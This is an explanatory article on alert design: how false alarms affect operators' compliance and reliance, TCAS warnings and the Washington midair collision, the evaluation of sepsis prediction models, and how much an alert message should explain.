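Many working systems have the problem this arithmetic predicts. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells security software, in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and reported that 83 per cent were false. They also cite estimates that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of hospital alarms are invalid.

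### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses also change the operator's behaviour in different ways. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, the operator's tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well while no alert sounds. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), illustrates the difference with a fire alarm. People comply with the alarm when they leave the building as soon as it rings, and rely on it when they take its silence to mean there is no fire.

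The distinction came from an earlier experiment, reported in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones throughout.

If compliance and reliance are separate responses, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this in two studies with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

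Eye tracking helps to explain this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave 39 student pilots a similar mission with ten system failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were 60 per cent reliable. One of these aids gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

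| Aid | Failures detected when busy | Time to first look at the gauges when busy | Share of looking time on the gauges when less busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 s | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 s | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4.0 s | 19% |

Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures looked at the gauges promptly when it sounded, but they also spent more time watching them while it was silent. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and the researchers estimate that they then spent about seven more seconds checking that the alert was true. When they were busy, both groups detected fewer failures than pilots with no aid. Each pilot faced only a handful of failures, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

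A later experiment tested aids that made many more errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in 40 of each student's 80 scored trials. One imperfect aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were right in 60 per cent of trials.

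The false alarms hurt performance more than the missed failures did. Students with no aid detected failures with a d′ of 3.03, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid often missed failures and 2.04 for those whose aid gave false alarms. Only the false-alarm group did clearly worse than the students with no aid. That group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while the group whose aid often missed failures took 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with a perfect aid.

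The false alarms also reduced reliance. Even when no alert was sounding, students who received false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss, so it may lower trust in the aid as a whole.

This experiment was an extreme test because the aid with false alarms sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so its alerts gave the students very little information. But Ruskin and colleagues describe three later studies that also found some crossover in both directions, although false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. A badly set alarm can also weaken the response to a good one next to it. In experiments with several aids on one display, errors by one reduced trust in the others, though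 less so when there were eight.

Raising the threshold is not always the right choice, because it can increase misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to steer while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In their first experiment, the two-level alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters with other aircraft. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and four misses.

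The pilots did better with the lower threshold. Their d′ for detecting conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their steering error fell by about 11 per cent, presumably because they spent less time checking the traffic display themselves. When the steering was easy, they responded about a second later than with the higher threshold, which is a mild sign of reduced compliance. Each experiment used a different group of only 12 pilots, so the groups may have differed in ability. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in detection.

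With the lower threshold, the share of alerts that were true fell only slightly, from about 78 per cent to about 70. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems where events are so rare that most alerts are false. In the base-rate example, fewer than two alerts in 100 were true even before the designer lowered the threshold.

### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

Several of these pilots and students would have done better without their aid. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They defined reliability as the share of all occasions on which the aid was right, counting both hits and correct rejections:

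reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all occasions

One analysis scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with an automated aid than without it. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

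Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA with a stricter method. They used effect sizes instead of statistical significance and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided people. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossing point of 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent.

The evidence for any crossing point is thin. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse: the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens and the gauge experiment described above. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have found a crossing point.

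Reliability is also a poor measure when events are rare. The detector in the base-rate example is 95 per cent reliable, well above 70 per cent, but 98 per cent of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.9 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing an air traffic tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool passed their test if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and failed if they counted none. They recommended asking controllers which pairs were close enough to be worth counting.

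All the studies also gave people the raw data, so they could do the job without the aid. An engineer whose only indication of the engine's temperature is the alarm might be better off with one that is right half the time than with none. I would use the 70 per cent figure only as a reason to compare the operator's performance with and without the aid.

### Cry wolf in air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Besides the laboratory evidence, Conklin and colleagues cite hospital research that found the effect among clinical staff. But the best-known field study in air traffic control found little sign of it.

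An automatic alert flashes for air traffic controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come closer than the required minimum distance within two or three minutes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts at American control centres. They judged 45 per cent to be false, with a range from 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

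*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the analysis, covers five facilities and also reports that those with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

About 55 per cent of alerts were true here, as in the gauge experiment, but the students slowed down and the controllers did not. The share of true alerts can't by itself explain that difference.

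A better explanation is that controllers' main job is already to watch for conflicts, with the alert as a backup, whereas the students had to leave one task to check another. Controllers also often understand why an alert is false. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of two converging aircraft, where the controller knows that one will soon turn towards the runway. The alert is unnecessary, but it correctly describes what would happen if neither aircraft turned, so it gives the controller little reason to distrust the system.

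Ruskin and colleagues credit the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. That probably helps, but they also describe a 2010 study by Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman in which an automated aid's false alarms and misses seriously harmed air traffic controllers' performance. Training alone does not seem to protect people from unreliable automation.

The field study could also have missed part of the effect. Radar tracks show when an aircraft turned, but not whether the controller noticed the alert or how much attention it took. The centres may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, and none had the extremely high false-alarm rates found elsewhere. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances.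 *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that, in upper airspace over West Africa, expert reviewers classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, so a controller there could work for months without seeing a true one.

People can also deal with false alarms by turning the system off, and a study of responses to working alerts will not detect this. Ruskin and colleagues note that a gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been inhibited for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew.

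It helps a designer to consider how the operator would notice the problem without the alert. An engineer who is busy elsewhere on the ship and never watches the cooling water is more like the students than the controllers. The lack of a cry-wolf effect among controllers is therefore weak evidence that an engine-room alarm can safely be false half the time.

### Alerts that state how likely they are

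A designer can also set two thresholds. A reading between them produces a warning that something may be wrong, and a reading above the higher one produces an alarm that something probably is. Researchers call this a likelihood alert. It gives the operator a reason to treat weak and strong evidence differently.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested the idea with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies while a monitoring system checked a container of finished product every eight seconds. Half had a two-state system with a green light and a red one. The others had a three-state system, which added an amber light for "possibly too high". Both systems raised the same total number of alerts, but 88 per cent of the three-state system's red alerts were true.

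People with the amber light trusted their system more, responded to more of its red alarms and did better on both tasks. Some participants could also open a picture of the container to check whether an alert was true. This improved their decisions with either system, but it hurt their work on the orders only with the two-state system.

Wickens and Colcombe had found no such benefit in their cockpit experiments. Their three-level alert did not improve the detection of conflicts overall, and in the first experiment steering error was about 7 per cent higher with it. But the middle level appeared when another aircraft would pass three or four miles away, so the pilots may have taken it as a measure of distance. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether it was a true likelihood alert. An extra level also gives the operator more to interpret, and in the second experiment the visual version slowed responses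 when steering was difficult.

Using two thresholds does not make the detector more accurate. The lower one still produces many false alerts, and if operators learn to ignore amber, they will miss the real events that never reach red. So the designer must decide what an operator should do at each level. For the engine, amber might mean checking the temperature again in two minutes, while red means going to open the valve.

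AI models can replace the coloured levels with a number, such as an 80 per cent chance of an intrusion. In computer security, according to Conklin and colleagues, the standard approach uses a model's confidence or uncertainty to choose which cases a person reviews. Unlike showing the operator a likelihood, this may mean that no one sees a case that falls below the threshold. Conklin and colleagues object that the approach assumes the reviewer always has the same capacity, so their proposed submarine system would combine the model's confidence with an estimate of the crew's load.

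A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that about half of the alerts marked "50 per cent" turn out to be true. Calibration can fail when a model moves to a new site, even if it recognises events just as well there. Suppose one check in 20 in the training data involves a real event, and the model correctly gives a pattern a 50 per cent chance of indicating one. At a site where only one check in 1,000 involves an event, the same pattern would indicate a real event 1.9 per cent of the time. Unless someone recalculates the figure for the new base rate, the operator will see "50 per cent" on alerts that are almost always false.

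## Choosing how early to warn

An early alert gives the operator more time to think, but it is more likely to be false because it rests on weaker evidence. Warning early also increases the number of alerts, since some conditions would have cleared up by themselves before a later alert sounded.

### How much time the operator needs

A designer can find the latest useful moment for an alert by counting back from the harm:

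minimum lead time = time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + the system's own delay

The last term is the time the process takes to respond after the operator acts. The designer also has to allow for any delay in raising the alert. If a hospital computer recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes, for example, the alert can appear up to 15 minutes after the change that caused it.

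For the ship's overheating engine, the alarm has to sound at least nine minutes before the shutdown: seven for the engineer to open the valve and two for the cooling water to take effect. The temperature rises one degree a minute, so the alarm has to sound by 88°C to prevent the shutdown at 97°C.

These are typical times, and if half of all responses take longer, an alarm at 88°C will come too late about half the time. Designers should therefore set the alarm using a slow but plausible response time.

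### Where the gain stops

A model's prediction horizon is how far ahead it predicts. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which ward patients will deteriorate and can choose a horizon of between two and eight hours. In this illustrative example, 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and at every horizon the hospital sets the threshold so that the model catches 16 of them. At longer horizons, patients who will deteriorate are harder to tell apart from the rest, so d′ falls and catching 16 of them produces more false alarms.

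A full response, from the nurse noticing the alert to the treatment taking effect, takes one to five hours, with every duration in that range equally likely.

| Horizon | d′ | False alarms | Treated in time if staff answer every alert | Treated in time if staff can answer only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.5 | 48 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 hours | 2.25 | 78 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 2.0 | 121 | 12 | 9 |
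| 5 hours | 1.8 | 166 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 1.5 | 250 | 16 | 6 |

With unlimited staff, warning more than five hours ahead brings no further gain, because five hours is enough for even the slowest response. Extending the horizon to eight hours only adds 84 false alarms.

If the staff can answer only 100 alerts and can't tell which are true, warning more than about four hours ahead doesn't help more patients. At four hours there are 137 alerts, so the staff answer 73 per cent of them and reach about nine of the 12 patients they could have helped. At eight hours they help fewer patients than at three. A hospital can make its own version of this table by running the model on past records and timing how long its staff take to respond.

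### Two-stage warnings in the cockpit

A designer can also have the system warn twice, as the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners does. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and works independently of air traffic control. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") alerts the crew to an aircraft that may become a threat. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

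TCAS mainly uses time instead of distance. It divides the distance between the two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing, so five nautical miles at 450 knots gives 40 seconds. It does a similar calculation for altitude. Two aircraft on almost parallel courses can drift very close while the calculated time stays long, so the system also alerts at a fixed minimum distance. The FAA's guide to TCAS gives these thresholds, in seconds before the closest approach:

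| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 | 35 |

Longer thresholds protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alerts, especially near airports, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built collision warning systems that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the systems would raise too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace for crews to trust them.

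The traffic advisory gives the crew 10 to 15 seconds to look for the other aircraft and prepare for an instruction. They must not manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The early warning lets them notice the problem and do some of the diagnosis before they have to act.

The resolution advisory gives the crew an instruction because they have no time to work out what to do. TCAS assumes the pilot will respond within five seconds and gently reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. By a rough calculation, an aircraft flying level at 8,000 feet would then move about 460 feet up or down in the 25 seconds available, but only about 335 feet if the pilot took ten seconds to respond. The system aims for at least 350 feet of separation.

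The two crews also have to move in different directions, but if each decided alone, both might climb. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange data and choose complementary instructions, but this works only if both crews follow them. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew's TCAS instruction was to climb and the other's was to descend. The first crew followed a controller's order to descend instead, while the second followed their TCAS instruction, so both aircraft descended.

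Even a direct instruction can be unclear. Some pilots responded to the TCAS instruction "Adjust vertical speed" by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent, so the current version uses "Level off" instead. The FAA estimated in its safety studies that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90 per cent, although it would also cause a few.

### When the second stage is missing

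On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with a regional airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. About 20 seconds earlier, the airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory from their collision avoidance system, TCAS, but it gave them no instruction for avoiding the helicopter. According to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), TCAS does not issue such instructions below 900 feet during a descent. The system's designers chose that limit to reduce nuisance alerts.

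The captain was turning towards the runway and controlling the aircraft's speed and path, while the first officer was checking that the approach stayed stable. Bramble (2026), the investigator who presented the NTSB's work on the crews' performance, concluded that neither pilot had much capacity to search for traffic. They would probably have taken avoiding action earlier if they had received an instruction. Investigators also asked five of the airline's pilots what altitude limit applied, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who doesn't know the limit may take the lack of an instruction as a sign that the danger is small.

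In simulations, a newer system, ACAS Xa, gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. Lowering the minimum altitude at which it gives instructions to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. A lower limit would probably also bring back some of the nuisance alerts that the original limit prevented.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that equipment receiving the position broadcasts of other aircraft could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. It could have alerted the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. By September 2026, the FAA had not said whether it would require the equipment.

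### How well AI models predict sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous failure of the body's organs in response to an infection. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals later used.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. It caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were true. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings may have come after a doctor had already suspected an infection. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites these results to argue for testing such models before hospitals adopt them.

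Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each health system, they chose the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
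|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| High scores per true one, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| High scores per true one, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High scores per true one, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

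The new version did better than the old one at every site, but it still missed 40 per cent of cases at these thresholds. The lead times cover only the patients it caught.

The last three rows apply different time limits to the same high scores. If a score counts as true only when sepsis follows within four hours, a clinician must check between 24 and 69 high scores to find a true one. If any later sepsis during the stay counts, the number falls to between four and eight. A hospital can't compare two models' precision unless both figures use the same time limit. In the illustrative ward example, a longer horizon increased false alarms because the number of deteriorating patients stayed at 20, but here a longer limit counts more patients as true cases.

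The lead times may also look better than they are. The study's definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the model is partly predicting when clinicians will suspect an infection. The alerts were also live during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures, the study would count that as the model detecting sepsis before the doctor did.

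Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying the model while it ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals. It caught 62 per cent of cases, with a median lead time of two hours. There were six false alerts for every true one when the researchers counted by patient, and 24 when they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour. The hourly count is closer to a nurse's experience, because one patient can trigger several false alerts in a day.

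Other sepsis models make very different trade-offs. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) describes one with a sensitivity of 26 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and another with 90 and 64 per cent. If 33 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the first model would catch about nine of them and raise 19 false alarms, while the second would catch 30 and raise nearly 350.

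Models for general deterioration often look further ahead. The model in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) predicts death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Such models can also reduce the work of finding each true case. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff had to check 4.9 alerts from statistical models to find one real deterioration, compared with 7.1 from simple scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs.

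### Do patients do better?

An alert can come hours early and still make no difference to a patient. The doctor may already have recognised the problem, may ignore the alert, or may have no better treatment to offer. False alerts can also do harm. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* warns that early prediction may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

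Researchers sometimes treat lead time as a benefit in itself. *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* ran a model on old records and found that it flagged children a median of 6.2 hours before doctors recognised sepsis. The paper then estimated that early alerts would cut deaths from 29.7 to 19.6 per cent, using another study as evidence for the effect, but no child in the simulation received earlier treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found that only three had measured patient outcomes after staff began using the alerts.

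Randomised trials give the clearest evidence, but they are few and their results vary. In an early intensive-care trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, 9.0 per cent of patients monitored with a machine-learning alert died, compared with 21.3 per cent of those monitored without it. The trial had only 142 patients, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result substantially.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two trials in emergency departments. One randomised 598 patients and combined a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics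 within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent. The median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because care was already fast and the alert had little room to improve it.

Other results were null or uncertain. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), Scott and colleagues found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes they measured. Verma and colleagues found fewer deaths after a hospital introduced an alert for deteriorating patients. But when they compared this change with the change in a control group over the same period, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

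Many of the most favourable results come from studies that did not randomise patients. The best known concerns TREWS, a sepsis alert that monitored more than 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. But both groups had the alert, so the comparison shows, at most, the value of responding quickly. Clinicians may also have responded faster to patients whose infections were easier to recognise and treat.

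*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed Korean hospitals as they introduced an AI alert at different times. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7 per cent died in hospital with the system and 9.8 per cent without it. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 22 per cent lower with the system. The study found no clear evidence of faster treatment. Patients with alerts were switched to stronger antibiotics an average of 2.6 hours sooner, but the confidence interval ran from about 11 hours sooner to five hours later. The alert may have helped in a way the study did not measure, or care may have improved for other reasons.

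ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14 per cent relative fall in deaths among flagged patients in English hospitals, who were 35 per cent more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies that associated sepsis alerts with 19 per cent lower mortality. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert system by whether it changes care safely, including how many alerts it raises and whether it leads to overtreatment.

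Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment when someone has a clear job to do in response, but weaker evidence that it saves lives. A larger trial, planned in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), may help. It would introduce an alert in Korean hospitals in a random order, which would help separate the alert's effect from other changes over time. The study's first author works for VUNO, a medical AI company.

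### What the remedies cost

Hospitals can stage their alerts as TCAS does. *Application of an AI-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* (Xie, Shi and Peng, 2026) describes a children's emergency department in Guangzhou where a yellow alert goes to a senior nurse and an orange one to the nursing team leader. A red alert calls a doctor, who must come within 15 minutes or, in the worst cases, immediately. Of 1,233 children who were later admitted to hospital, 48 per cent triggered the warning system, and 11 per cent of those went to intensive care. The study did not test whether the alerts helped the children, but its figures show that an early first stage means extra assessment for many patients who will never need the last stage.

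A quieter option is to show the early signs as a trend on a display and save the sound for later. A nurse can then see a patient's breathing rate rising over six hours without being interrupted. This only works if somebody looks at the display. The helicopter pilots in the Washington collision carried tablets that could show nearby aircraft, but they wore them strapped to their thighs. Bramble concluded that the pilots probably did not look at the tablets on that route, where pilots fly low and rarely look away from the view outside. They probably could not have heard any spoken warning from the tablets either, because the tablets were not connected to the helicopter's intercom.

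A hospital can also send early signals to people who aren't already busy with the patient. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that called such a team automatically. Fewer patients died after the alert was introduced, but the team also received more calls.

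*Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which monitors patients remotely across 19 hospitals. In its evaluation, mortality was lower and there were fewer intensive-care admissions. A separate team spares the ward nurse some interruptions, but the hospital has to pay for it, and its members may not know that a patient's odd reading is normal for that patient. The team also needs time to contact the ward, which adds to the minimum lead time.

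Waiting for a second measurement can remove many false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, requiring two positive checks cuts the chance to 0.25 per cent. But a badly attached sensor will probably be wrong both times, so the real improvement is usually smaller. The second check can also miss a real event, and waiting shortens the lead time. At Emory, a quarter of the correct sepsis warnings came 0.7 hours or less before sepsis, so an hour's wait would have delayed all of those until after sepsis began. At Michigan, where the median lead time was 7.3 hours, the same delay would have mattered much less.

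TCAS uses a short version of this remedy. If another aircraft is climbing or descending towards one in level flight, the system can briefly delay an instruction to see whether the other aircraft levels off. During a patient's first hour, Epic's model also waits for a blood count before its scores are used, because early scores without one varied too much. Wong and colleagues had to leave out between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria before a blood count was available.

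Hospitals sometimes silence further alerts about a patient after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's ability to identify patients who would develop sepsis fell almost to chance, because early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the illness. The simulation could not account for a nurse who might remember the first alert and keep watching the patient. A safer rule would let a new alert through if the patient's score rose sharply during the silence.

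## Deciding how much the message should explain

An alert message can tell the operator what is wrong, where, why, what to do and how certain the information is. The "why" is the explanation, which may cover the reason the system raised the alert or the fault it has inferred. A good explanation can save the operator some diagnosis, but it takes time to read or hear, and during a flood of alarms that delays the operator's attention to the others.

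### The time each part takes

The alarm for the ship's overheating engine, set at 81°C, could carry any of these messages.

| Length | Message | Time to read | Time to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Engine 2 hot. Open cooling valve. | 1.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Medium | Auxiliary engine 2 is overheating. Open its cooling valve by hand within 14 minutes, or the engine will shut down. | 5 s | 8 s |
| Long | The medium message, plus: The temperature has risen from 75°C to 81°C in six minutes while the load has stayed the same. Cooling-water flow has fallen by a third, so the likeliest cause is a clogged cooler, with a probability of 70 per cent. | 15 s | 24 s |

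The times are based on a reading rate of four words a second and a recorded speaking rate of two and a half words a second, both ordinary for plain prose. Real spoken alerts may be slower.

Most of the long message's 24 seconds go on the explanation.

| Part of the long message | Words | Time to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 3 | 1.2 s |
| What is wrong | 2 | 0.8 s |
| What to do, and by when | 9 | 3.6 s |
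| What happens otherwise | 6 | 2.4 s |
| Why | 33 | 13.2 s |
| How sure the system is | 7 | 2.8 s |

An operator can stop reading a written alert after the first line, but has to hear a spoken one through or find a way to cut it off.

Whether the last two parts are worth their time depends on how often the stated cause is right. Suppose they take ten seconds to read. A correct cause saves the engineer a minute of diagnosis, and a wrong one wastes two minutes. If the cause is right with probability p, the average saving in seconds is

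60p − 120(1 − p) − 10

This is positive only when p is above 72 per cent. At 70 per cent, the long message would slow the engineer down by four seconds on average. The savings here are invented, but a designer can measure real ones in a simulator.

People can also take much longer over charts and diagrams. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thought aloud while they examined several kinds of explanation of an AI model's predictions. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the quickest kind and more than 30 on the slowest, though thinking aloud itself takes time. Explanations slowed clinicians very little in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Clinicians estimating the age of a fetus took 17.2 seconds per image with an AI's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with an explanation as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

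### Leaving out what the operator already knows

If an engineer is already expecting trouble from engine 2, the warning "engine hot" may be enough. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this kind of shortening with 114 people recruited online, who supervised four simulated delivery drones.

The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each drone, including battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click any that crossed its limit. No colour or flashing marked the dangerous values, so participants had to read the numbers or understand a spoken alert. Each scene lasted 17.25 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75 or 30 per cent of the problems. Each participant worked through 20 scenes, ten with each kind of briefing.

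For 56 participants, a baseline assistant announced problems in the order they arose, naming each in full ("drone 3, battery low"). When it ran out of speaking time, it could only beep. The other 58 had a planner that chose which problems to mention and when, and could shorten the alert to "battery low". Neither assistant had enough time to cover everything.

The planner uses the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers choose words by predicting what a listener will make of them. In its simplest form, each possible message gets a score:

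score = log(probability that the listener identifies the right problem) − cost of saying it

Suppose each second of speech lowers an alert's score by 0.5. The full alert takes 2.8 seconds and leaves no doubt, so it scores −1.4. The short one takes 1.7 seconds. A participant whose briefing mentioned drone 3's battery might be 90 per cent sure what "battery low" refers to. The short alert then scores about −1.0, so the planner chooses it. A participant without that briefing has a 25 per cent chance of picking the right drone out of four. For that participant, the short alert scores about −2.2, so the planner names the drone.

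The version in the experiment applies this reasoning to a whole sequence of alerts, because a long alert now may leave no time to announce a new problem three seconds later. It estimates how each alert would change the listener's beliefs and selects the sequence that should keep those beliefs most accurate about whatever is critical at the time.

| | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All problems caught | 85.8% | 78.5% |
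| Caught when the briefing covered 75% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Caught when the briefing covered 30% | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Late problems caught | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that got an alert | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Scenes in which participants found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The difference after the fuller briefing was not statistically significant. Most of the planner's advantage came when people knew little in advance, and the advantage was largest for problems that arose late in a scene. By then the baseline had used up its speaking time and gave no alerts about the 332 late problems its users faced. The planner covered 83 per cent of its users' late problems.

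Participants coped well with the short alerts. Their first click was correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for someone who took the words literally and picked at random. By the end of a scene, they had found a correct value after 95 per cent of short alerts and 98 per cent of full ones. They needed about 0.6 seconds longer to work out a short alert after it ended, but the alert itself was 1.1 seconds shorter, so they still finished about half a second sooner. Vaguer alerts worked less well, and participants caught only 73 per cent of problems when one alert could refer to three.

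The planner's users reported no more mental effort or frustration than the baseline's users. But the two groups were about equally accurate when the researchers asked them after each scene which values had become critical. One participant described forgetting each problem as the next came up. People can evidently respond to an alert in time and still be unable to describe events well to a colleague later.

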